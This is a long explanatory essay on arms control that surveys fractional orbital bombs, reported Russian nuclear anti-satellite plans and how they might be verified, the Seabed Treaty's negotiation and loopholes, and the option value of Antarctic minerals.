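By then FOBS had lost most of its value. From the early 1970s American satellites could detect the heat of a missile launch anywhere on Earth, so a southern route no longer guaranteed surprise. Soviet submarines could fire from much closer to the American coast. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that a FOBS might have avoided, and the United States closed its only missile-defence site in 1976.

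The SALT II treaty, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, closed the loophole. In Article IX the two countries agreed not to develop, test or deploy systems for placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit, "including fractional orbital missiles". This went much further than the Outer Space Treaty, which restricts only where a state puts its weapons. A separate understanding required the Soviet Union to dismantle twelve of the eighteen launchers and let it convert the other six for missile tests.

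SALT II never came into force, because Carter asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would respect its limits anyway, and the Soviet Union retired its FOBS missiles during that period. The treaty may have influenced the timing, but the missiles were ageing and no longer served their purpose.

The START treaty of 1991 repeated the ban on fractional orbits and lapsed in 2009. New START, its successor, left the ban out and expired in February 2026. China was not a party to any of these agreements.

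### China's test in 2021

In July 2021 a Chinese rocket carried a hypersonic glide vehicle most or all of the way around the world. Such vehicles can steer through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. The Financial Times revealed the test that October and reported that the vehicle missed its target by about two dozen miles. China's foreign ministry said the country had been testing a reusable spacecraft. The Pentagon later estimated that the flight covered about 40,000 kilometres, roughly the Earth's circumference, and lasted more than 100 minutes.

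Nobody has alleged that the vehicle carried a nuclear weapon, so the test did not breach Article IV even if it completed an orbit. The test suggests that the Soviet idea has become useful again. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and now keeps most of its long-range interceptors in Alaska, positioned against attacks from the north. A weapon arriving from the south could avoid them.

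### Thousands of satellites as a target

The United States accuses Russia of developing a weapon that would attack satellites, whereas FOBS and the orbital bombs of the 1960s were meant for attacking the ground. Satellites have become a far more valuable target since then. Cotterell (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*, counts 24 satellites that were in orbit during the American Starfish Prime nuclear test of 1962 or were launched in the following weeks. At least a third of them were damaged. By January 2026, more than 13,000 satellites were in low Earth orbit, which extends up to an altitude of about 2,000 kilometres.

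The Soviet Union also prepared to destroy American satellites, but it faced far fewer of them. It developed conventional weapons to threaten the relatively small number of American early-warning satellites, according to *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), a study by the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia. The study finds that both Soviet and Russian planners have treated destroying American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war.

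A single nuclear explosion could disable both SpaceX's Starlink network, which Ukraine's army relies on, and the hundreds of small satellites that the US Defense Department is deploying for missile warning, missile tracking and communications. Interceptors that destroy one satellite at a time are of little use against a network of thousands like Starlink, because the owner can lose dozens and keep the service running, and may be able to launch replacements faster than the attacker can build interceptors.

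It would also disable other countries' satellites, including Russia's and China's. But Russia has only a few hundred, so it would lose much less than the United States.

### How trapped radiation disables satellites

*Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (Petersen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) models a one-megaton nuclear explosion 500 kilometres above the South Atlantic. X-rays from the explosion would immediately disable satellites that were fairly close and not shielded by the Earth, which made up only 2.9% of the total in the model.

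The radioactive remains of the bomb would do far more damage. As they decay, they release fast electrons, which form a belt of trapped radiation like the one Starfish Prime created. The electrons spiral along the Earth's magnetic field lines, bounce between the hemispheres and drift around the planet. Satellites pass through the belt repeatedly, and each pass adds to the radiation dose in their electronics until a component fails.

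Petersen and colleagues assumed that a satellite would fail after absorbing 40,000 rads behind two millimetres of aluminium. At the belt's most intense point, a satellite would absorb that dose in about 22 minutes. In the model, a quarter of the satellites failed within a day, 78% within three days and 98% within a week. The researchers also tried a tolerance three times higher, and smaller bombs.

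| Size of explosion | Satellites lost at the lower tolerance | Satellites lost at the higher tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megaton | 98% within a week | 72% within a week, 97% within 15 days |
| 100 kilotons | 90% within about a month | 90% within about three months |
| 10 kilotons | 92% within a year | 19% within a year |

Failed satellites cannot steer out of one another's way. The model predicted about 19 collisions in the first year after a one-megaton explosion, compared with about one without an explosion. Air resistance would gradually clear the lower orbits, but replacement satellites could face radiation and debris for years.

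These figures depend on where the bomb explodes. The South Atlantic is close to a worst case because the Earth's magnetic field is unusually weak there, which concentrates the electrons at the heights where most satellites fly. After an explosion near the magnetic equator over parts of the Indian Ocean or Indonesia, the electrons would drift into the atmosphere and no lasting belt would form. The model also gives every satellite the same tolerance, although military ones are usually much better protected. But across a wide range of assumptions about the number of electrons, the time needed to disable 90% of the satellites varied only from about two days to ten.

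### What a weapon gains from waiting in orbit

The growth in satellites has clearly increased what a state could gain from a nuclear explosion in space, but it is less clear that a state would gain from keeping the bomb in orbit beforehand, which Article IV forbids. Petersen and colleagues note that a missile could carry the bomb up instead, as a rocket did for Starfish Prime. A missile on the ground is legal, and it is easier to maintain and harder to watch than a bomb in orbit. The 1963 test ban forbids exploding a bomb in space, whether it has just been launched or was already in orbit.

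In Cole's Newsweek article *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, accepts that a nuclear explosion in space is technically possible but thinks there are better ways to cause one than stationing a weapon in orbit.

A bomb in orbit might still have some advantages over a missile. Its owner could set it off without a launch that American sensors might mistake for an attack on the United States. It would also be a standing threat to every satellite in low orbit, which a government might find useful in a crisis even if it never meant to use the bomb. But the threat would work only if other governments knew about the bomb, and they could then track it and prepare to destroy it. Stationing the weapon in orbit may therefore add little to what a missile already provides.

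### Cosmos 2553 and the warnings of 2024

Russia launched the satellite Cosmos 2553 in February 2022. It circles the Earth every 127 minutes at a height of about 2,000 kilometres, in a region of strong natural radiation that few satellites use. According to *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (Danagoulian, 2025), Russia describes it as part of a radar surveillance system. Russia has also said that the satellite tests how electronics withstand radiation.

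In February 2024 the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the Outer Space Treaty, and said Russia had not deployed it. Vladimir Putin replied that Russia opposed nuclear weapons in space. In May Mallory Stewart, an American official, said the radiation in the orbit of the Russian satellite Cosmos 2553 was too weak for the accelerated testing that Russia had given as its purpose. In an assessment published that year, the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon.

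Accounts conflict about what Cosmos 2553 carries. Danagoulian, a nuclear physicist at MIT, writes that the United States has said the satellite may contain components of a nuclear weapon. Podvig says that American officials eventually acknowledged it carried nothing nuclear. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Moscow Storage Wars*, an episode of a podcast on arms control, describe it as a dummy that tested the systems needed to keep a nuclear weapon in a high orbit. A dummy warhead would not breach Article IV, though it would mean that Russia was preparing for a breach. Outsiders cannot see inside the satellite to check.

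On 24 April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia objected that the text singled out weapons of mass destruction, while Russia wanted a ban on all weapons in space.

Russia's veto proves little about the satellite, though it looks suspicious because Russia says it already accepts the obligation in question. The draft also called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit, and Article IV permits developing them. Russia could have opposed that clause because it was building such a weapon or because it did not want to accept a new restriction written by its rivals.

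### The reports about Sputnik-S

On 23 November 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, before the end of the year. According to *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December* (Lewis, 2026), the reports appear to rest on intelligence warnings from early November that NATO members had recently shared with one another. According to these warnings, Sputnik-S had been fully built and in storage near Moscow for several years, and Russia could launch it within 60 days and have it ready for use soon afterwards.

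The American allegations of 2024 had not included a launch date. David Ignatius of the Washington Post had already used the name in December 2024. FPRI's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026), which Lewis and Stein helped to write, treats the German investigation as corroborating his report. That may overstate the investigation's value as corroboration, since both could come from the same intelligence services.

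Lewis notes that the German stories do not preserve the wording of the original warnings. They variously say that Russia "could" launch the satellite, that Western services assume it intends to, and that it apparently plans to. Intelligence analysts choose such words carefully to show how likely they think something is, so without the original wording a reader cannot tell how confident they were. The claim was reported with more certainty as it spread. Geo News' *Russia ready to launch nuclear-armed satellite* (2026), a version of a Reuters report, opens by saying that NATO members' intelligence services have "concluded" that Russia plans a launch this year.

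Cole reports that Germany's Space Command and its foreign intelligence service do not comment on intelligence assessments. Michael Traut, the head of Space Command, had spoken more cautiously in June, saying there was a "suspicion" that Russia "may be working on" the technology (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*).

Russia denies the reports. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch* (2026) covers the government's response the same day, and Cole quotes Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, as saying that the claims were hardly worth taking seriously. The Russian embassy in Berlin called them propaganda and said that Russia strictly obeys the Outer Space Treaty. Russia would presumably deny the claims even if they were true.

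Podvig's doubts carry more weight because he has studied Russian nuclear forces for decades and does not speak for the government. He calls the evidence that Russia plans to put anything nuclear in orbit "extremely thin" and says he is being generous. Lewis and Stein are less dismissive and believe the intelligence reports exist and may be right, but Lewis finds it strange that Russia would finish such a satellite and then store it for years. It is also unclear whether "fully built" means the satellite already contains a nuclear warhead.

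Even if every detail is correct, Russia would not break the treaty until it launched the satellite.

Russia launched a Soyuz-2.1b rocket from Plesetsk, in the north of the country, on 3 December. Xinhua's *Russia launches Soyuz-2.1b rocket carrying spacecraft* (2026) mentions one spacecraft and says the defence ministry did not give its purpose. *С Плесецка запустили ракету «Союз-2.1б» с военными спутниками* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, refers to military satellites without saying how many. Neither report connects the launch with Sputnik-S. Military launches from Plesetsk are routine, and another rocket of the same type had left on 7 November. But Cosmos 2553 was also launched from there, and Lewis and Stein were still watching the site for the launch of Sputnik-S in an episode published on 6 December.

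Russia has also reportedly decided to stop registering its military satellites with the United Nations. A 1975 convention requires its parties to report each satellite's orbit and general function. Russia has usually reported only that its military satellites perform tasks for the defence ministry, so other governments would lose little information about what is on board. But they would lose a formal record that Russia had launched each satellite and was responsible for it.

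### Could anyone detect a warhead in orbit?

In 1967, Cyrus Vance assured the Senate that a few hidden bombs in orbit would not matter. That assurance does not hold for a weapon against satellites, because one may be enough. Governments would now need to know what is inside a particular satellite, and they cannot learn that by tracking it.

A nuclear warhead gives off some radiation, but very little of it can be detected from far away. In 1989 American and Soviet scientists tested detectors on a nuclear cruise missile aboard a Soviet warship in the Black Sea. A Soviet helicopter picked up neutrons from the missile, but only from within about 100 metres.

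Danagoulian proposes using the very fast protons in the Earth's inner radiation belt to make the signal stronger. When one hits a heavy nucleus such as uranium, it knocks out many neutrons, a process called spallation. The formula he uses gives about 44 neutrons for a one-gigaelectronvolt proton. The casing of a thermonuclear weapon probably contains more than 100 kilograms of uranium, whereas ordinary satellites are mostly aluminium and lighter materials, which produce hardly any neutrons this way.

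The detector would fit on a small satellite and have two square panels, each 30 centimetres across, set 10 centimetres apart. Thin layers of diamond would register protons and electrons so the system could ignore them. The panels would record where a neutron struck each one, its energy and the time between the two hits. Together, these measurements would show roughly where the neutron came from. The inspecting satellite would pass four kilometres below the suspect satellite to tell that satellite's neutrons from those rising out of the atmosphere.

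A weapon in the orbit of Cosmos 2553 would emit about 15 billion neutrons an hour, by Danagoulian's figures. About seven an hour would reach a detector four kilometres away, which would register fewer than one a day, or an average of five in 7.2 days. If neutrons arrive at random, the probability of registering at least one in that time is 1 − e⁻⁵, or slightly more than 99%. The chance of a false alarm in the simulations was no more than 1.1%. Because the signal is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, ten inspectors one kilometre away could together expect the same count in about an hour.

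The method has several weaknesses:

- Danagoulian has tested it only in simulations, and the equipment would have to survive intense radiation.
- The main calculation assumes that the weapon has no shielding. Hydrogen-rich material around the warhead would absorb or slow many of the neutrons.
- Lead and tungsten also produce neutrons, and so presumably would a nuclear reactor, which satellites may lawfully carry.
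- The fast protons are most common between about 1,800 and 3,700 kilometres above the magnetic equator. A warhead in a much lower orbit would produce a weaker signal.

Time may be the most serious problem. According to the German reports, Sputnik-S would be ready soon after launch, while a single inspector would need to observe it for a week once in position. Nobody has built such an inspector. Governments might also hesitate to accuse a nuclear power on the basis of five neutrons.

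The inspector would need to come so close that it could alarm the satellite's owner. Danagoulian cites several approaches to within 4 to 12 kilometres that did not cause a serious crisis, including a Russian satellite's approach to a commercial satellite in 2022. But a government might react differently if the target were a secret nuclear weapon.

Danagoulian's study has since appeared in *Nature*. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) proposes another method, in which inspectors direct radiation at a satellite and measure what comes back. This method does not depend on natural protons, but the inspector has to carry a radiation source, and the satellite's owner might regard the beam as an attack.

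Inspection before launch would be technically easier because the detector could stand beside the satellite, but the obstacle is getting countries to consent. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed inspections in 1963, presumably to protect spy satellites, and Russia could make the same objection today. A neutron measurement through a closed container would reveal less than a visual inspection. Cotterell describes a November 2026 report by three research organisations whose options include pre-launch inspection, joint tests of detectors and rules for handling disputed evidence. The report concludes that verification is "feasible" but may advance slowly. Cotterell thinks the United States, Russia and China could discuss verification in the talks on nuclear risks that they recently agreed to hold.

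Proving a breach would not remove the weapon. Russia could veto any Security Council action, as it did in 2024. Lewis and Stein discuss whether the United States might capture Sputnik-S in orbit with its X-37 spaceplane, but the warhead might explode if anyone interfered with it.

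## The Seabed Treaty and the military uses it left alone

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 does not restrict missile submarines, underwater microphones or conventional weapons, and it lets a state do as it likes within twelve miles of its own coast. Negotiators made these exceptions deliberately to get states to sign, and the superpowers would have refused without most of them. The exceptions now also determine whether the treaty could stop a seabed missile that Russia is reportedly developing.

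### What a missile on the seabed would have offered

In the 1960s both superpowers wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack. Deep water would hide a missile on the seabed from aircraft and satellites, and the missile would make no engine noise and need no crew. The American company General Dynamics worked on such a weapon, called Orca, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, considered putting large missiles in silos on the ocean floor or on crawling vehicles controlled through umbilical cords. An American intelligence estimate of August 1968 covered other possibilities, including missiles in individual capsules, launch sites tunnelled out from the shore and unattended nuclear mines.

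Engineers were also learning to work at greater depths. In *The Seabed Arms Control Issue 1967-1971*, Barry (1972) thought new steels, titanium and reinforced plastics might allow submarines to operate 20,000 feet down.

Submarines already hid missiles at sea. By 1967 the US Navy had 41 missile submarines, carrying 656 missiles. A submarine can move away if an enemy finds it, its crew can repair and guard its missiles, and it can return to port for maintenance. A missile in a capsule on the seabed has none of these advantages. Its owner would also struggle to send it a firing order, because most radio waves hardly penetrate seawater.

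In a study attached to Smith's *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1969), American officials wrote that the United States had no plans for seabed weapons and that such weapons did not appear to be worth their cost.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the United States might one day need seabed missiles and that a treaty carried "a potential for grave harm", according to *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense* (Ware, 1969). The Soviet Union had more than twice as much land on which to spread its missiles, but the United States had easier access to the deep Atlantic and Pacific, and better marine technology. The Chiefs therefore expected the United States to benefit more if seabed missiles ever became worthwhile.

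### Malta's proposal and the two drafts

The treaty began with a proposal in August 1967 by Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations. He asked the organisation to reserve the seabed for peaceful purposes and use its mineral resources for everyone's benefit. The General Assembly set up a committee that December. The military questions went to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union.

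The American government had reasons to negotiate that had little to do with seabed missiles. The nuclear powers had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to pursue disarmament, and other countries wanted to see some. In another 1969 memorandum, Smith told the White House that the seabed was the only item on the Geneva agenda that "appears to be negotiable". According to the March study, seabed talks could also reduce the pressure for a complete ban on nuclear tests, which the government found much harder to accept.

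On 18 March 1969 the Soviet Union presented a draft treaty that would have banned every military use of the seabed more than twelve miles from the coast. Parties would have had to open all their seabed installations to one another. The American draft of 22 May would have banned only weapons of mass destruction in fixed positions. It applied from three miles out and gave parties no right to enter an installation.

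### Why underwater microphones decided the scope

Since the 1950s the US Navy had been laying microphones on the ocean floor and connecting them by cable to stations on shore. Low-pitched engine noise travels a long way through water, so operators could follow Soviet submarines far out at sea, including those carrying nuclear missiles. The Soviet draft would have outlawed this network, which, according to FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, the United States regarded as essential to its defence.

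Demilitarisation would have required the Soviet Union to give up much less than the United States, so the Soviet government could more easily propose the more generous-sounding treaty. The Joint Chiefs wrote in April 1969 that the United States had more military and commercial installations on the seabed than any other country, and that the Soviets were believed to have "little or nothing" there.

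The microphones also shaped the American position on inspection. For years the United States had insisted that arms control agreements include inspection, but Ware now told the defense secretary that the Pentagon was reversing this view. The Chiefs argued that a right to inspect would not help anyone find a hidden weapon but could put the United States under pressure to reveal where its own devices were and what they did. Keeny and Halperin, who both worked for the National Security Council, pointed out in *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* (1969) that the United States would be in the awkward position of asking for less inspection than the Russians had offered.

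In public, the American delegate Adrian Fisher gave other reasons, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting* (1969). He said that entering an installation at great depth would be dangerous and expensive. He also said that the Soviet text took its inspection rule from the Outer Space Treaty's provision for the Moon, where no state had territorial claims, while many states claimed parts of the seabed. Fisher's points were sound, but the internal papers show that secrecy mattered at least as much to the armed forces, as it presumably had with satellites in 1963.

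### The compromise of 1969

On 19 August 1969 the Soviet Union dropped its call for demilitarisation and accepted a ban on weapons of mass destruction alone, provided the United States accepted a twelve-mile zone. The State Department's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969) interpreted this as a wish to show support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty with a measure both sides could agree on.

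The Pentagon still wanted a three-mile limit, mainly because of a separate negotiation over territorial seas. The United States recognised territorial seas of only three miles, but it was willing to accept twelve in return for a right to sail and fly through straits. If every coastal state claimed twelve miles, their waters would enclose more than 100 straits. The Pentagon did not want to accept twelve miles in an arms treaty and get nothing in return. Fisher had also argued that a three-mile limit would add some two million square miles to the banned area.

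Smith's *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers* (1969) answered that hardly any other government supported a three-mile limit, and that a disclaimer could keep the treaty separate from claims at sea. The United States dropped the three-mile limit, and the disclaimer became Article IV, which says that nothing in the treaty affects any state's claims at sea.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the treaty should ban only "fixed" weapons. The Joint Chiefs wanted this limit so that the United States could still build mobile launchers, but the Soviet Union wanted the word removed. The State Department agreed to remove it if the negotiating record made clear that a submarine would not break the treaty by anchoring to the seabed or resting on it. Diplomats could add, but only if asked, that this exception did not cover vehicles able to travel only in contact with the seabed,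 which meant that the treaty banned nuclear-armed crawlers.

The superpowers presented a joint draft on 7 October 1969 and revised it three times in response to other governments. Coastal states wanted protection for their rights, and smaller states doubted that they could detect a violation. The final text lets a party ask another state to help it check for violations.

The General Assembly approved the treaty on 7 December 1970 by 104 votes to 2. El Salvador and Peru voted against it, and Ecuador and France abstained. The three Latin American countries all claimed waters extending 200 miles from their coasts, which probably explains their votes. France had suggested a wider ban and never joined. Another 21 states signed but have not ratified. China did not join until 1991.

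### What the articles cover

Article I bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on the seabed, and also any structure or launcher "specifically designed" to store, test or use them. Even an empty nuclear launcher on the deep seabed would therefore be a violation. The word "specifically" weakens the clause, because a state could say that its launcher was for conventional missiles. The orbital ban has no such clause. The March 1969 study recommended including launchers in the seabed ban, partly to avoid the kind of dispute that had followed the Soviet Union's fractional orbital missile.

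The ban does not apply to a coastal state within twelve miles of its own shore. It still applies to other states there, except on the seabed beneath the coastal state's territorial waters, where it applies to no one. A country could therefore invite an ally to put nuclear weapons beneath its territorial waters. The American government wanted to keep this option, and the State Department's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969) allowed its diplomats to confirm it to NATO members who asked.

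The State Department agreed to call Article III's right of observation a right to "verify" on the understanding that the right gave no access to installations and did not require states to disclose lawful activities. Fisher described what an observer might look for, such as hatches large enough for a missile, equipment for receiving orders, or an airlock for maintenance crews.

The 1968 intelligence estimate was less reassuring. Analysts thought the United States could probably detect seabed missiles in the open ocean before a substantial number became operational. They thought a small number of capsules, especially in enclosed seas, would probably escape notice for some time, and they saw minimal chance of finding unattended nuclear mines. American officials accepted the treaty anyway because they thought one or two hidden weapons would not be worth the trouble of cheating. The Senate had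 accepted the orbital ban for much the same reason. The analysts also expected a state that wanted to escape the ban to prepare in secret and then withdraw openly, which takes three months under Article VIII.

Article V commits the parties to negotiate further measures against an arms race on the seabed. More than fifty years later, they have not agreed on any. The unratified SALT II treaty would have extended the ban to the beds of internal waters.

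Article VII required a conference after five years to review the treaty in light of new technology. The parties met in 1977 and concluded that the treaty had proved effective, although nobody was known to have tried to put a weapon on the seabed in that time. They reached similar conclusions in 1983 and 1989. They had planned to meet again no earlier than 1996, but in 1992 the Conference on Disarmament, the successor to the Geneva committee, judged further reviews unnecessary, according to FAS's *The Seabed Arms Control Treaty*. Treves (1980), in *Military Installations, Structures, and Devices on the Seabed*, had already observed that governments seemed to have stopped paying attention to military objects on the seabed once they had concluded the treaty.

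### A ban on what nobody planned to do

Alva Myrdal represented Sweden at the Geneva talks for twelve years and was present when Fisher introduced the American draft. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), she accused the superpowers of running the arms race between them while offering other countries agreements that hardly limited either side. The Seabed Treaty fits that description because it banned a weapon that neither superpower was known to be deploying and did not restrict where their missile submarines could travel.

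The secret American papers, which Myrdal could not have seen, support much of this criticism. Officials recommended the treaty partly because it would not affect any American programme. In the spring of 1969 Sweden had proposed its own draft of a complete nuclear test ban, and the officials hoped that a seabed agreement would make such proposals easier to resist. The treaty may therefore have done some harm, if it took time and attention from a test ban that would have limited weapons both sides were building. The harm was probably small, because the superpowers were already deadlocked over inspections for a test ban.

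President Nixon said that the treaty would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start". Its defenders did not claim that it would remove any weapons. Fisher told the Geneva committee that agreement might become impossible once either side had begun to deploy seabed weapons. His warning is plausible, given what happened to the balloon-bombing ban once airships worked. The Joint Chiefs' objections also suggest that the Pentagon would have fought harder to keep seabed missiles if it had owned any.

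The March study also argued that a treaty could discourage weaker nuclear powers from using crude seabed bombs to blackmail their neighbours. That argument has held up less well, because the treaty does not bind the kind of states the officials had in mind. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have all acquired nuclear weapons without joining it.

### Russia's Skif missile

In May 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR described a Russian project to station nuclear missiles on the seabed. The missile, Skif ("Scythian"), is reportedly a modified version of the Sineva, which Russian submarines carry. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary, crews would lower the missiles several hundred metres in silos or containers, where they might stay for long periods before being launched remotely. The first tests reportedly took place several years ago.

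Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s secret “Skythen” project would station nuclear missiles on seabed* (2026) reports that Western intelligence services have been watching the Zvezdochka, a 96-metre Russian ship with cranes and loading ramps, based in Severodvinsk on the White Sea. A special submarine, the Sarov, may also be involved in the project. The journalists used satellite images, Russian scientific databases and historical documents, and interviewed officers and experts.

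These accounts all come from the same German investigation, so they do not confirm one another. They also differ in certainty. Ukrinform's *Russia reportedly developing secret project to deploy nuclear missiles on seabed* (2026) says that Russia "may be pursuing" the project, while Euromaidan Press reports that NATO has identified the missile by name. Six months earlier, the Russian site www1.ru (2025) had published a similar description, quoting the commentator Sergei Marzhetsky. He says a submarine would drop the missile in a sealed container that would turn upright before launch, but he doesn't appear to have inside knowledge. The evidence that Russia has worked on such a missile is fairly good, but none of these reports shows that Russia has left a nuclear-armed one on the seabed.

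If Skif works as described, Article I forbids it anywhere beyond the twelve-mile zone. The container would count as a launching installation even before it held a warhead. Russia could not easily use the exception for submarines, because a container that sits on the seabed until launch is not a vessel.

Russia may put Skif missiles on its own side of the twelve-mile line, which could be far from shore. In 1969 American officials worried that the Soviet Union would claim whole seas, such as the White Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, as internal waters and measure the twelve miles from their mouths. The United States proposed measuring from the low-water mark everywhere, but the final Article II refers to a 1958 convention and to international law, which left room for disagreement. Russia treats the White Sea as internal waters. If that claim is valid, Russia could put nuclear missiles anywhere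 on its seabed without breaking the treaty, and other parties would have no right under Article III to check.

Russia would lose little by keeping the missiles in the White Sea. By a rough calculation, Severodvinsk is 7,300 kilometres from Washington, and the Sineva can reportedly fly more than 8,000. Russian ships and aircraft could guard the missiles there, whereas a foreign navy could find and recover one in the open Atlantic. A missile closer to the United States would arrive sooner, but Russian submarines can already launch from closer range.

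It is less clear why Russia would want the missile. Helge Adrians, a German expert cited by RBC-Ukraine, thinks motionless missiles would be hard to find with sonar, and RBC-Ukraine also mentions savings on crews, fuel and submarines. Marzhetsky presents Skif as an answer to Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence with weapons in space. That argument is weak because a Skif missile is an ordinary ballistic missile once it leaves the water, and the defence would be as likely to hit it as one fired from a submarine. Skif would help Russia mainly if its submarines became easier to track and it needed another place to hide missiles. The Joint Chiefs considered a similar possibility for the United States in 1969.

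### The Poseidon torpedo

Poseidon is a nuclear-armed torpedo with its own small reactor, which should let it cross an ocean. Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018 as a response to American missile defences. On 29 October 2025 he said that a submarine had launched one and that the torpedo's reactor had powered it for a certain time, as Liang and Karamitsu report for the Arms Control Association. *Russia deploys Poseidon nuclear torpedoes and Satan II ICBMs* (Aris, 2026) describes the Khabarovsk, a new nuclear-powered submarine designed to carry Poseidon. Poseidon is much better documented than Skif, though most claims about its performance come from the Russian government.

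The Seabed Treaty does not cover a Poseidon torpedo aboard a submarine or travelling through the water, because neither is on the seabed. A Poseidon left on the bottom to wait for orders would be a harder case. Russia could compare it to a submarine resting there, which the negotiators agreed to allow. But the negotiators were discussing vessels that carry weapons, and a torpedo is itself a weapon. Leaving one on the ocean floor for months looks very much like emplacing a nuclear weapon there.

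| Object | Beyond the 12-mile zone | Inside the owner's own zone |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missile in a silo or container, such as Skif | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Empty launcher specifically designed for nuclear missiles | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Nuclear-armed vehicle that can only crawl on the bottom | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Missile submarine, moving or resting on the bottom | Allowed | Allowed |
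| Poseidon aboard a submarine or under way | Allowed | Allowed |
| Poseidon left waiting on the bottom | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| Microphones and conventional weapons | Allowed | Allowed |

### Sensors and cables today

The exception for sensors mainly protected the United States in 1969, but Russia now benefits from it too. *Seabed War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the Russian defence ministry's directorate for deep-sea research. The directorate has specialists who can work at depths ordinary submarines cannot reach, crewed and unmanned deep-sea vehicles, and networks of seabed sensors. The Zvezdochka also belongs to it. If another government revived the Soviet proposal of March 1969, Russia would have much more to lose than the Soviet Union did.

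Western governments now worry more about sabotage of undersea cables and pipelines than about seabed missiles. Cutting a cable may break other laws, but it does not breach the Seabed Treaty, and neither does planting conventional explosives beside one. The Soviet draft would have banned such explosives beyond twelve miles, but it would also have banned the microphones that help navies detect submarines, including any that might lay the explosives.

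## Antarctic mining and the cost of giving up an unknown resource

Governments could compare a bomb in orbit or a missile on the seabed with the missiles they already had, but they had no similar way to value Antarctic minerals. Ice covers more than 98% of the continent, so geologists had seen very little of its rock when states banned mining there in 1991. No company had drilled for oil off its coast. The minerals were unlikely to be worth mining for decades, but they had a small chance of proving very valuable.

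### Option value

Option value is what a government or firm gains by keeping a choice open. A state that leaves mining legal can wait for better information and then mine only if the deposits are rich.

In an invented example, a mine would cost 100 to develop, and the minerals have a 10% chance of being worth 400 and a 90% chance of being worth 20. Their average value is 58, so a state that mined now would expect to lose 42. But a state that learned the true value before spending anything would mine only in the good case, for a profit of 300. A 10% chance of that profit is worth 30. If the state learned the value only after 30 years, discounting at 5% a year would make the right to decide later worth about 7 today.

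Greater uncertainty makes the option more valuable. If the minerals had a 10% chance of being worth 580 and were otherwise worthless, their average value would still be 58, but the option would be worth about 11.

A ban destroys less of this value if states can lift it easily. If they were certain to lift it in year 50 once they knew the minerals were valuable, the state would lose about 4 from the extra 20 years of waiting. If a single opponent could keep the ban in place forever, the state might lose all 7.

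Leaving Antarctica alone also preserves the option of mining it later, because a government can repeal a ban but can't undo an oil spill. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when development is irreversible and better information is expected, society should be slower to develop than average costs and benefits suggest. Uncertainty about Antarctic minerals was therefore a reason to delay mining without ruling it out for ever.

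### Sovereignty and the Antarctic Treaty

Seven states claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlap, and Australia's covers about 42% of the continent. Nobody claims Marie Byrd Land, a large sector facing the Pacific. The United States and Russia recognise none of the claims but say they have grounds to make their own.

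Twelve states, including the seven claimants and both superpowers, adopted the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It covers everything south of 60 degrees south (Japan's Ministry of the Environment, 2026). The treaty bans military bases and nuclear explosions and guarantees freedom of research. Article IV sets aside the territorial dispute without settling it. A state that signs neither gives up its own claim nor accepts anyone else's. Nothing it does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

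This arrangement suits scientists, who do not need to own the ice they study. A mining company needs a licence, a government to pay royalties to, and the right to keep rivals away from its deposit. Any rule about who could issue the licence would have implied who owned the land. The negotiators left minerals out of the treaty, so for its first three decades it did not forbid mining.

### Oil prices and the search for rules

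Around 1970, mining companies asked the British and New Zealand governments about licences to explore in Antarctica. In early 1973 the *Glomar Challenger*, an American research ship drilling in the Ross Sea, found traces of natural gas in the sediment. Such traces are common and do not show that an oil field is nearby. But that autumn Arab producers cut off oil to the United States and other countries, and within months the price rose from about $3 to about $12 a barrel. A second shock took it above $30 by 1980.

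The US Geological Survey published reviews of Antarctica's resources in 1974, 1983 and 1991, according to *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Japan's national oil company began surveying the surrounding seabed in 1980.

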